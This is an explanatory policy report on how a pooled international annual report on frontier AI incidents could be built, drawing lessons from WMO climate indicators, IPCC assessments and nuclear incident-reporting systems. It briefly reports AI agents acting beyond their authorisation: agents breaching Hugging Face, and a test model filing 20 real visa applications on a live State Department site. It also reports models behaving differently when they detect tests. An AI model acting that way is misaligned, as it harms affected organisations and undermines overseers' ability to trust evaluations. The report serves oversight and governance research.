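# A pooled international annual report on frontier AI capabilities, risks and incidents

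## What a pooled annual report is, and why one is wanted for frontier AI

A pooled report is a recurring publication that combines data from several independent suppliers by one stated method. Climate science, nuclear power and aviation have international reports of this kind, with data from national agencies, operators and outside experts. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, does not have one yet. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. The companies and laboratories that train these models, called developers here, compete with one another, and their governments distrust one another.

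A government with no special access can still learn much about what the models can do. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) charts the best published scores on several public tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the top score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Officials can look up these scores in minutes, and they can also read developers' system cards and safety frameworks. System cards describe how a model was trained and tested, and safety frameworks set out how the developer plans to handle dangerous capabilities. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

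The public record on safety is much thinner. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this stays inside the company. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use such models to automate AI research itself, with limited outside oversight. Government testers are better placed than the public, but according to the UN panel they mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, apart from some legally required disclosures. So an official can establish that the models improved last year, and by how much on particular tests, but cannot find out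 whether they also became more dangerous in use or better safeguarded.

### Assessments, indicators and registers

Three different products go by the name of "report" in this field, and a good deal of confusion follows.

An assessment is an expert judgement of what the published research shows. The *International AI Safety Report* is one; its disclaimer describes it as a synthesis of existing research. Its writers can weigh studies against each other and say where experts disagree, even on questions that nobody has measured, but they cannot include evidence that nobody has published. For example, Bengio and colleagues find that cases of AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are, and an assessment can only record that gap.

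A yearly set of indicators has more in common with national accounts. A safety indicator measures how dangerous or how well safeguarded AI systems are, using the same method each year. One example is the share of harmful requests that models answer on a fixed test. A figure of 4% means little by itself, but a fall from 9% to 4% is informative if the test, the scoring and the harness (the software, tools and settings through which a model takes the test) all stayed the same. In AI they seldom do, because tests become less useful over time. The UN panel notes that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, which can then no longer separate a very capable model from a better one, and that models may have memorised published answers. Whoever maintains the series must then change tests, and run the old and new ones side by side for a while so that the trend can still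 be followed.

A register of incidents lists individual events, with the date, the system involved and the consequences. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, maintains one for AI, and so does the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People learn from a register by reading its cases. Its totals are an unreliable measure of how much is going wrong, because they also rise when more people report.

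A pooled report could include both indicators and a summary of incidents, and a later assessment could draw on it. Pooling is its particular difficulty, because suppliers who would never show each other their raw figures have to agree on what to count and then hand over the results.

### From mandate to release

A pooled annual report might include, for example, the number of times per million sessions that an AI agent does something outside its authorisation. Before anyone can publish that figure, the report needs a mandate from a body with enough standing to request it and set its scope. The General Assembly resolution that established the UN panel confines it to the non-military domain, and a similar mandate for the report would exclude every military agent from the count. The organisers then have to choose indicators and define them clearly enough for engineers at rival firms to apply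 them in the same way. Without a clear definition, firms could disagree about whether an agent that opened a file it did not need had acted outside its authorisation. The organisers also have to find data suppliers, in this case the companies that keep the agents' logs, and persuade or oblige them to take part.

The data cutoff is the date after which the editors leave new evidence out. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, used evidence published before December 2025. Once the data are in, someone other than the supplier has to check them, for instance by recounting from a sample of logs. Without this step, a pooled report is only a collection of company claims. Checking the data is different from review, in which outside experts read the draft and object to its conclusions. The existing international assessments are already reviewed extensively, and nominees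 of more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on the 2026 report. But reviewers rarely see the logs behind a draft's conclusions.

Approval rules determine who can stop publication or demand a change of wording. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the *International AI Safety Report*, whereas the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes on the "broad consensus" of its members. A text that many parties could have blocked carries more authority but is probably less informative. Release dates tend to follow the diplomatic calendar. The UN panel published its report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Geneva governance meeting it was meant to inform.

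### Counting what goes wrong

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorisation. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Official definitions can be narrower. According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only potential, the OECD calls the event a hazard.

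A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one involving a model that Anthropic was testing. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Nobody had told the model to do this, so the episode was also an incident under the broad definition. Under the OECD's definition, it was presumably a hazard. Two registers could therefore accurately record the same event under different headings, and their yearly totals would then differ because of their definitions rather than anything AI systems did.

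The visa applications also illustrate reporting lag, the time between an event and its appearance in the record a report draws on. The model filed them in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October, about five months after the earliest.

A denominator is the amount of use or activity by which one divides a count of incidents to get a rate: sessions run, say, or hours of agent activity. Its importance is easiest to see with fictitious numbers. Developer A reports 12 unauthorised actions in a year and developer B reports 3, so A looks four times worse. But A's agents ran 4 million sessions and B's only half a million. That gives 3 per million for A and 6 per million for B, and now B looks twice as bad. There is a further catch, because the rate that a developer reports is the true rate multiplied by the share of events that it notices and passes on:

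reported rate = true rate × share noticed and reported

If A catches one unauthorised action in four and B catches three in four, the true rates are 12 and 8 per million, so A is worse. Each correction has reversed the ranking. A report that gave only the raw counts would have ranked A as worse for the wrong reason, and one that gave only the detected rates would have made A look better because its monitoring was poor.

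Nobody could make these corrections across the whole industry today. The UN panel finds that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting users' privacy, so any usage figures they published would probably not be comparable. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see that usage at all. This is a large omission, since Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. They argue that open models and agents urgently need incident reporting that is independent of the developers. Such reporting would at least provide a count of incidents, even where usage is unknown.

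### The evidence dilemma

Both of the large international assessments argue for better data by describing an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The UN panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting. It says that governments need evidence for consequential decisions but may get it only after the time to decide has passed.

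A rough calculation suggests that a yearly report may also arrive too late. It assumes a reporting lag of five months, as with the earliest visa applications, and a cutoff two months before release, as with the *International AI Safety Report*. On the day before the next edition appears, the newest events a minister could be sure of finding in the current edition would be 19 months old. The UN panel cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held for 19 months, the systems in use would handle tasks 6.5 to 27 times as long as those the report described.

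An annual report is therefore poorly suited to warning governments about new incidents. They want something faster for that, and Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. But many decisions do not depend on last week's events. Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and a legislature that wants to know whether safeguards are getting better or worse would find figures 19 months old much more useful than none.

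Pooling can only partly resolve the dilemma, which Bengio and colleagues trace to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that developers have and others lack. Pooling helps with the missing information but does little to close the scientific gaps. If no test reliably predicts how a model will behave in the real world, combining results from ten developers will not make them reliable. Tests can mislead because models have become better at distinguishing them from real use and may behave differently when they detect one.

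Still, the missing information is important enough to justify the attempt. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries called in October 2026 for an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. But the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that month that the bloc's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

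### Four questions, and who holds the answers

Existing reports, in AI and in older fields, differ so much in form that one needs a common way to examine them. Four questions will do:

1. Who supplies the data?
2. Under what duty do they supply them?
3. How late do the data arrive?
4. Can one compare figures from different sources?

The identity of the supplier matters because suppliers have interests, and at present the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluations themselves. The duty to report may come from a statute, a contract, the rules of a club or only goodwill, and a supplier who reports voluntarily can stop in a bad year, when the figures would be most instructive. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers more detailed questions, including who receives the reports, how reporting is enforced, whether the reporter stays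 anonymous and what happens afterwards. Lateness is the sum of the reporting lag and the wait between cutoff and release. Comparability is probably the hardest of the four. In red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, the outcome can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model may use, so two developers who both report "no serious weakness found" could mean very different things.

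Four groups hold the data that a pooled report on frontier AI would need. Developers have the most, and Charnock and colleagues sort what developers should disclose about internally deployed models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have results from several rival developers, but politics can interrupt their access. The US government blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, and lifted the block only in October 2026, according to CNA. Regulators receive, or will soon receive, reports required by new rules in the European Union, California and New York. Outside testers, such as the research organisation Epoch AI, whose figures underlie the UN panel's chart of benchmark scores, are free to publish what they find, but they can examine the inside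 of a closed model only if its developer gives them access.

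## Climate reports: the WMO's yearly indicators and the IPCC's multi-year assessments

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather, climate and water, publishes yearly climate indicators in its *State of the Global Climate*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988, writes multi-year assessments. WMO's report is much closer to a pooled AI report because it combines new data from many suppliers every year, though proposals for an "IPCC for AI" take the IPCC's assessments as their model.

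### Who supplies the yearly report

WMO produced the latest full edition, *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), with national weather services, international data centres, climate research institutions and other UN bodies. It has eight headline indicators: carbon dioxide in the air, temperature near the Earth's surface, ocean heat, sea level, ocean acidity, glaciers, sea ice and the Earth's energy imbalance. The last of these, new in this edition, is the difference between the energy reaching the planet and the energy leaving it. The report then describes a selection of the year's extreme weather and includes a case study on heat and health. WMO leaves out forecasts, policy advice and in-depth scientific discussion. The report has two pages on each indicator and nine on datasets and methods.

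The data suppliers differ by indicator, and WMO's *Datasets and Methods* (2026), a supplement to its regional climate reports, traces each figure to its source. For rainfall, national weather services maintain the gauges and send their readings through WMO's telecommunication system, and the German weather service compiles them into a global dataset. For glaciers, national and regional programmes measure the ice on site, and a monitoring service in Zurich keeps the database. The trend comes from a small set of reference glaciers, each with more than thirty years of measurements. Weather services have little role in the sea-level data, because satellites measure the height of the ocean and the French space agency maintains the record.

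Extreme weather needs another method, because no instrument can measure which floods mattered most. WMO surveys the national services every year, and lead authors choose the key events for the regional reports by their impact, extent and relevance. A weather service can measure how much rain fell but rarely knows how many people were driven from their homes. WMO's *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026) explains that this information comes from the UN's refugee, migration, food and agriculture agencies and from the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre. An AI report would need a similar division of labour, because a developer has the logs of what its agent did, but the affected bank or hospital knows more about the damage.

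Most of the checking takes place before drafting begins. WMO accepts a temperature dataset only if it covers nearly the whole globe, a peer-reviewed paper describes it, its makers have dealt with known systematic errors, and the public has access to regular updates. All the indicators must rest on published methods and open data, so an outside scientist who doubts a headline figure can recompute it without WMO's help. The supplement gives less information about the text itself and sets out no procedure for reviewing drafts. That probably matters less for a set of indicators than for an assessment, where much of the judgement lies in the wording. Readers can also compare WMO's account with other yearly surveys, such as *The State of the Climate in 2025*, which NCICS, a climate institute in North Carolina, presents as a peer-reviewed international effort.

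### Provisional and final figures

WMO publishes each year's results in stages. It issued *2025 set to be second or third warmest year on record* (2025) on 6 November 2025 to inform that year's UN climate conference. With data only for January to August, WMO (2025) estimated that the world was 1.42 ± 0.12 °C warmer than before industrialisation. In mid-January, WMO published a figure of 1.44 ± 0.13 °C for the whole year, and the full report in March gave about 1.43 ± 0.13 °C. WMO did not explain the last change in its March announcement, but 0.01 °C is far smaller than the stated uncertainty.

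WMO is following the same cycle for 2026. It released a provisional update on 9 November, the opening day of the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, and put the global temperature for January to September at about 1.47 °C above the pre-industrial average. According to WAM's *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026), the figure will probably rise by the end of the year, because a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, has been building since August. The final report should follow in March 2027, as Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026) notes. Delegates therefore have a figure they can use during the conference, labelled to show which months it leaves out.

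Some indicators take longer to compile than others. The temperature for 2025 was ready two weeks after the year ended. Greenhouse gas figures take much longer. In March 2026, WMO had consolidated global figures only up to 2024, though readings from individual stations showed that concentrations had kept rising in 2025. The consolidated figures for 2025 were in the November update, according to Financial Express' *A hotter planet, a stronger El Nino* (2026). WMO publishes each series up to the latest year it has, rather than delaying the whole report until every series is ready. An AI report could easily do the same. Its benchmark scores might run to last month, while its audited incident rates stopped a year earlier.

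### From eight datasets to one temperature

On 14 January 2026, WMO (2026) announced that the average surface temperature in 2025 was 1.44 °C above the 1850–1900 average. The figure combines eight datasets from separate groups. The American agencies NASA and NOAA, the research organisation Berkeley Earth, the Japanese weather agency and Europe's Copernicus climate service each produce one, and Britain's Met Office produces another with the University of East Anglia. WMO added the other two in 2026: DCENT, from researchers in Britain and the United States, and the China Merged Surface Temperature dataset.

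Six of the groups start from thermometer readings from weather stations, ships and buoys, and fill the gaps statistically. The Japanese and Copernicus datasets are reanalyses, meaning their makers feed past observations, including satellite data, into a computer model to reconstruct the weather everywhere, even where nobody measured it.

Climate scientists work with anomalies, which are differences from the average of some earlier period at the same place. WMO averages these rather than the temperatures themselves. A thermometer on a hillside reads lower than one in the valley below, so the average temperature depends heavily on where the thermometers are. In a warm year, though, both will usually read above their own averages by a similar amount. WMO estimates the actual average temperature for 2025 at 15.08 °C, but with an uncertainty of around 0.5 °C, nearly four times that of the 1.44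 °C anomaly.

For each dataset, WMO subtracts that dataset's own average for 1981–2010 from the value for 2025. It then adds 0.69 °C, the IPCC's estimate of how much warmer 1981–2010 was than 1850–1900, and averages the eight results. Since the answer was 1.44 °C, the eight anomalies before this addition must have averaged 0.75 °C:

0.75 °C (2025 above 1981–2010) + 0.69 °C (1981–2010 above 1850–1900) = 1.44 °C

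WMO first compares 2025 with 1981–2010, a period when all the datasets have plenty of data, and then adds one agreed estimate of the warming between 1850–1900 and 1981–2010. The thermometer datasets go back to the nineteenth century, so WMO could compare 2025 with 1850–1900 directly within each one. But measurements from 1850–1900 are sparse, and the datasets differ more for those years than for recent decades.

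The uncertainty has two components. WMO puts the uncertainty in the 0.69 °C at 0.12 °C, combines it with the spread among the eight datasets, and gets 0.13 °C. If it follows the usual rule for independent errors, which is to add the squares and take the square root, the spread can contribute only about 0.05 °C:

√(0.12² + 0.05²) = 0.13

Rounding makes the 0.05 approximate, but clearly most of the uncertainty about 2025 comes from the nineteenth century.

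This means two years can be compared more precisely than their overlapping ranges suggest. WMO (2025) put 2024 at 1.55 °C, also give or take 0.13 °C, which gives a range of 1.42 to 1.68 °C for 2024, against 1.31 to 1.57 °C for 2025. If the IPCC's 0.69 °C is too high, it is too high by the same amount for both years, so the error cancels and only the much smaller spread remains. The exact difference of 0.11 °C still calls for caution, because WMO used six datasets for 2024 and eight for 2025, and part of the gap could come from the two additions. WMO's statement that 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the three warmest years in all eight datasets avoids this problem.

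A safety indicator for AI could also measure the trend well even if it measured the level poorly, but only if its errors stayed constant. Suppose a developer catches a quarter of unauthorised actions every year. When the reported rate halves, the true rate has halved too. But if better monitoring raises the share caught to half while the true rate halves, the reported rate doesn't change. Climate scientists have had decades to find and correct such changes in their instruments. The sea-level record, for example, includes a correction for drift between 1993 and 1998 in the readings from a radar on one of the first satellites.

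DCENT and NASA's GISTEMP ranked 2025 as the second warmest year on record, and the other six datasets ranked it third. Instead of adopting the majority ranking, WMO wrote in January that 2025 was one of the three warmest years, and in March that it was the second or third, depending on the dataset.

The groups use independent methods, so their agreement to within 0.05 °C is good evidence that no single group made a serious mistake in its processing. It is weaker evidence against an error in the measurements themselves, because the groups share many of the same thermometers and such an error could affect several datasets in the same direction. The reanalyses help here because they also use satellite data. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be several teams analysing the same developer's logs. If the developer had left something out of the logs, all of the teams would miss it.

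### Why weather services hand over their data

Temperature readings from Peru and Finland can go into the same average because the weather services that collect them follow common rules. According to WMO's *World Climate Data and Monitoring Programme world map*, the global datasets are based on daily and monthly observations by the weather services of its then 189 members, which follow WMO standards for collecting, checking and exchanging data. Scientists then adjust the records for changes in measurement, such as a new instrument or a station that moved.

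Members' duty to share data rests on a treaty, the WMO Convention of 1947, which requires them to do their utmost to carry out the decisions of the organisation's congress. In 2021 the congress resolved that members shall exchange core weather and climate data free of charge and without restriction. Members face no penalty for failing to do so, but a member that finds a technical requirement impracticable must tell WMO why.

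Governments probably share weather data more out of self-interest than because of the treaty. Weather crosses borders within hours, and a national service that relied only on its own stations could not forecast very far ahead. Every service therefore needs its neighbours' observations every day and sends its own in return. The climate record is largely a by-product of this exchange, so governments needed little persuading to report their temperatures for a yearly climate report. AI developers have no similar daily need for one another's incident logs.

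A weather service also has little to gain by hiding a warm year. High temperatures are not its fault and do not cause it to lose customers, and satellites and neighbouring stations would soon reveal the warmth anyway. An AI developer with a high rate of unauthorised actions has an obvious reason to keep quiet, and outsiders have no comparable way to observe what happens inside the company.

Political rivalry has not kept Chinese data out of WMO's reports. In 2026 WMO added China's dataset to its global average, which also uses datasets from NASA and NOAA, and by May it was using a second Chinese dataset in its regional reports. The groups that produce these datasets need little trust in one another because each publishes its method and results. If one dataset ran persistently hotter or colder than the rest, it would stand out on WMO's chart, and the group that produced it would have to explain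 why.

### Gaps in the national data

WMO never has complete data from every country. Weather stations are concentrated where people live, and regular monitoring of Antarctica began only in 1958. The producers of the thermometer datasets use statistical methods to estimate the missing values from the measurements they have. This works fairly well for temperature because an unusually warm month in one place is often unusually warm for hundreds of kilometres around. Rainfall is patchier, and WMO warns that interpolation can add uncertainty where there are few gauges.

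The gaps remain visible in the published results. For its regional temperature maps, WMO takes the median of the datasets in each grid square, so that one odd value cannot distort the map. It gives half the range of the datasets as the uncertainty. This range is usually larger near the poles and in regions with few stations. WMO also asks for more data where it can. Its regional method for Latin America and the Caribbean uses station temperatures from 32 countries and territories, including Cuba and Venezuela. A longer-running effort tries to recover old records from around the world.

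For some indicators, WMO uses a small sample and checks it against broader data. The reference glaciers are a tiny fraction of the world's glaciers and are unevenly spread, but satellite data with wider coverage also show widespread, accelerating ice loss. This agreement makes it unlikely that the trend only reflects which glaciers scientists measured.

None of this works for extreme events. If one country's weather service doesn't report a flood, WMO cannot infer it from a flood in a neighbouring country. WMO acknowledges that reporting capacity varies between countries, which may affect the number and type of events in its reports, and that the selection depends partly on expert judgement. It therefore presents these events as a selection rather than a complete count.

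AI incidents are more like floods than temperatures in this respect. Nobody can estimate one developer's failures by averaging those of its closest competitors, since their safeguards, products and customers may differ. If a large developer refused to take part in a pooled report, the editors could not estimate its incidents statistically and could only say whose data were missing. A fixed public test is closer to a thermometer, because outsiders can often run it on a model whose developer has sent them nothing.

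### How the IPCC works

The IPCC assesses published research in cycles of six to seven years and does not collect its own data. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how governments and experts divide the work in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help to define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports.

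An IPCC report starts with an outline that governments agree on. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects among them. Outside experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. The authors must address every comment, and the 2021 volume on the physical science received more than 78,000. Government delegates then meet with leading authors for a week or more and revise the summary line by line until no delegation objects. They accept the long chapters behind it as a whole, without editing them this way.

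The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for certainty so that readers can tell firm findings from tentative ones and each term means the same thing in every chapter. Authors state their confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they also use set terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. WMO's March announcement repeats one IPCC finding, held with very high confidence, that the present acidity of the ocean surface is unprecedented in at least 26,000 years. WMO's own indicators come with numerical margins of error and need less of this language because they describe measurements.

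The IPCC's procedure is slow. The 2021 volume could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January of that year. For climate this delay is tolerable, because the main findings change little in a few years and yearly indicators cover the time between reports. The WMO provides some of these indicators, and Forster's group at the University of Leeds (Forster 2026) updates twelve sets of others every year with methods that closely follow the IPCC's. The group also estimates that human activity caused 1.24 °C of the 1.26 °C of warming observed for the decade 2016–2025. The UN's scientific panel on AI has to report every year, and it has departed from the IPCC model partly for speed.

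The assessments and the yearly indicators depend on each other. WMO takes the 0.69 °C in its temperature calculation from the IPCC, so a committee of experts has already settled the most disputable number in the calculation, and WMO can reuse it every January without debating it again. The IPCC's assessments rely on the temperature datasets that WMO combines. Frontier AI has assessments of this kind but does not yet have the regular measurements.

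### Government approval and its critics

Critics of the IPCC object that line-by-line approval makes its findings too cautious. The delegates work by consensus, so a few determined governments can hold up a sentence until the others agree to weaken or drop it. In 2014, at the approval session for the volume on cutting emissions, governments removed charts of emissions by country income group from the summary because some feared that such groupings would be used against them in the climate negotiations. According to Oweke, approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

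Some of the caution comes from the scientists' own standard of evidence rather than from governments. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because its scientists judged that they did not understand the process well enough to put a number on it. A reader who took 59 centimetres for the worst case was badly misled. An AI assessment produced without government involvement could make the same mistake with a risk that nobody has managed to measure.

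Defenders of the procedure reply that approval commits governments to the findings. A minister cannot easily dismiss a sentence as the opinion of foreign academics after the minister's own delegation has agreed to it. In 2021 delegates, including those from major oil exporters, approved a statement that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. The authors can also refuse a change that contradicts the chapters, and whatever delegates cut from the summary usually stays in the chapters, as the charts from 2014 did. Most officials read only the summary, though, so they miss what was cut.

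The commitment is also weaker than its defenders sometimes suggest. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. They objected there mainly to endorsing the report as a whole, rather than to particular findings. Approval seems to make it harder for a government to deny a report's findings, without obliging the government to act on them or even to welcome the report.

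Whether this is worth the delay depends on the report's purpose. According to Oweke, too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, but complete isolation from governments makes the findings irrelevant to them. In treaty negotiations among nearly two hundred states, a cautious text that all have accepted may be more useful than a bold one that half reject. Wording that took a week to negotiate is less useful to a government that wants to know whether AI agents became more dangerous last year.

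WMO's temperature figure suggests a way to reduce the conflict, at least for measurable quantities. WMO fixed the dataset criteria and the main steps of the calculation before the 2025 numbers came in. After that, a government that disliked the result had very little to negotiate over, because anyone could repeat the calculation. Developers and governments could likewise agree on the definition of an unauthorised action, the denominator and the method of checking before any data arrived. They would then have to negotiate without knowing whose results would look bad, although they could still refuse to supply the data.

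## Nuclear and aviation incident reports: how rival operators share failures

Nuclear operators and airlines have pooled failure reports across borders for decades, although whoever had the failure often has good reasons to keep it quiet. They depend on each other's reports because, for example, inspecting the valves in one reactor can't reveal a stuck valve in another.

Rival operators share their failures because serious accidents have often followed milder incidents elsewhere. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there, who had not heard about the Ohio incident, made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted. Such precursors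 nearly always come before a serious nuclear accident, according to INSAG's *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008), a report by safety experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### Who files a nuclear report, and who may read it

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) set up a system for exchanging incident reports in 1978, and the IAEA opened it to all its members with nuclear power in 1983. It is now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, or IRS. The NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) lists 35 participating countries, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Iran. By 2022 there were 37, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*.

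Plants report to their own regulator under national law, not directly to the IRS. A national co-ordinator then decides which events would interest other countries. The guidelines cover events that matter for safety or that others could learn from, but leave the choice to the co-ordinator. For urgent matters, a short preliminary report can go out within a month of the event. The main report follows later, and NEA and IAEA mention no deadline for it. The system's original guidelines, which the OECD publishes, call only for information "as soon as practicable".

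A main report describes what happened, why it happened, how serious it was and what the plant did afterwards, often with diagrams and photographs. It goes into a password-protected database open to regulators, operators and technical organisations but not to the general public. NEA and IAEA argue that this restriction encourages openness among specialists, which is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the reports. Countries can still publish information about their own incidents. The American regulator, the NRC, posts *Event Notification Reports* on its website, with yearly indexes going back to 1999.

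The public gets a summary of the IRS reports about every three years. The 2020 edition covers 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, and the NEA and IAEA found human error or behaviour in 62% of them. It describes six events in detail, including one that involved corroded vent lines on the fuel tank of an emergency diesel generator. It does not compare countries or reactor types. An event from January 2015 took about five years to appear in this summary. The delay matters less than it would in AI, because specialists could read the original report much earlier, and because reactors run for decades, so their owners can still use a five-year-old lesson about corrosion.

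Filing is voluntary, but Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives it some legal backing by requiring governments to ensure that operating experience is collected, analysed and shared through existing channels. The convention has no penalties and relies on its 98 parties to submit national safety reports and question one another about them. According to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026), thirteen parties submitted no report for the April 2026 review, though none of them has a nuclear power plant. Another eleven were late, including China, which has dozens of reactors. The parties that took part asked 5,481 written questions, and all but 79 were answered.

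### Events that never reach the database

Countries file about 80 IRS reports a year. Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), the industry's own safety organisation, run more than 460 reactors, so the average reactor appears in the database roughly once every six years. The yearly total peaked at 231 in 1985 and was 77 in 2018. Plants may have become safer, co-ordinators more selective, or countries less willing to do the work, but the totals don't show which. The NEA and IAEA warn against treating a rise or fall in the number of reports as a change in safety.

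Participation is also uneven. The system includes about 37 countries, and people from 23 of them attended the co-ordinators' autumn 2025 meetings on recent events, according to NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems*.

Operators sometimes hide events. In June 1999, during a shutdown at the Shika plant in Japan, three control rods slipped out of position and set off an unplanned chain reaction that lasted about 15 minutes. The plant's owner, Hokuriku Electric, concealed it until March 2007, even though Japan licensed and inspected its reactors throughout that period. The IRS depends on national authorities and cannot find what an operator hides from them.

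Operators can fail to learn from even a well-filed report. In their summary of reports from 2015 to 2017, NEA and IAEA found events similar to those of earlier years, which suggests that plants had not always acted on the lessons. IAEA's *Now Available*, a notice about the summary, adds that the agency's safety review teams have found insufficient use of past experience to be a root cause of a number of significant events.

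### A severity scale for the public

The IAEA and NEA have a separate tool for explaining events to the public, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts developed it in 1990, drawing on similar scales in France and Japan. Each level is about ten times as severe as the one below it, so a level 5 accident is roughly a thousand times as severe as a level 2 incident. The examples below come from the IAEA leaflet *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*.

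| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986: widespread effects on health and the environment |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Russia, 1957: a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979: severe damage to the reactor core |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999: workers received fatal doses |
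| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellos, Spain, 1989: a fire disabled safety systems |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: a fault weakened the emergency power supply |
| 1 | Anomaly | A plant breaches its operating limits |

An event with no safety significance is level 0. To rate an event, officials look separately at the harm to people and the environment, the damage to radiation barriers inside the facility, and the state of the "defence in depth", meaning the layers of protection that should prevent or limit an accident. The final rating is the highest of the three:

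rating = max(people and environment, barriers and controls, defence in depth)

The scale therefore covers near misses. If every layer of protection at a power plant failed but luck prevented any harm, the event would still be rated level 3, but no higher, because levels 4 to 7 require actual consequences.

The country where an event happens normally rates it. Early ratings can be far off. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, and a month later at level 7. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the scale excludes military activities and malicious acts. The IAEA advises against using it to compare countries, because events at level 2 and above are rare and countries differ in how many minor events they make public.

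Almost 80 countries have an official responsible for INES, according to the European Nuclear Society, and the IAEA encourages them to post events of level 2 and above on a public website. How quickly they do so varies widely. On a late November 2026 copy of the list, IAEA's *Events*, the seven most recently posted events with a rating had taken 3 to 284 days to appear, with a median of 56. Mexico's regulator reported a theft of medical isotopes in three days, while Spain's took five weeks to post an event at the Cofrentes power plant. The longest delay was for a British worker's inhalation of radioactive material in October 2025, which appeared on the list the following July. Routine health monitoring had found the exposure, so some of that time may have passed before anyone knew about it. Iran's regulator posted several air and missile strikes near radioactive sources within three days,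 with no rating, presumably because INES does not cover attacks.

### A club of operators

After Chernobyl, nuclear companies outside the Soviet Union learned that an accident at someone else's plant could turn the public against their own. They responded by forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that operators from 31 countries signed its charter in Moscow in May 1989. WANO now has more than 125 members and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

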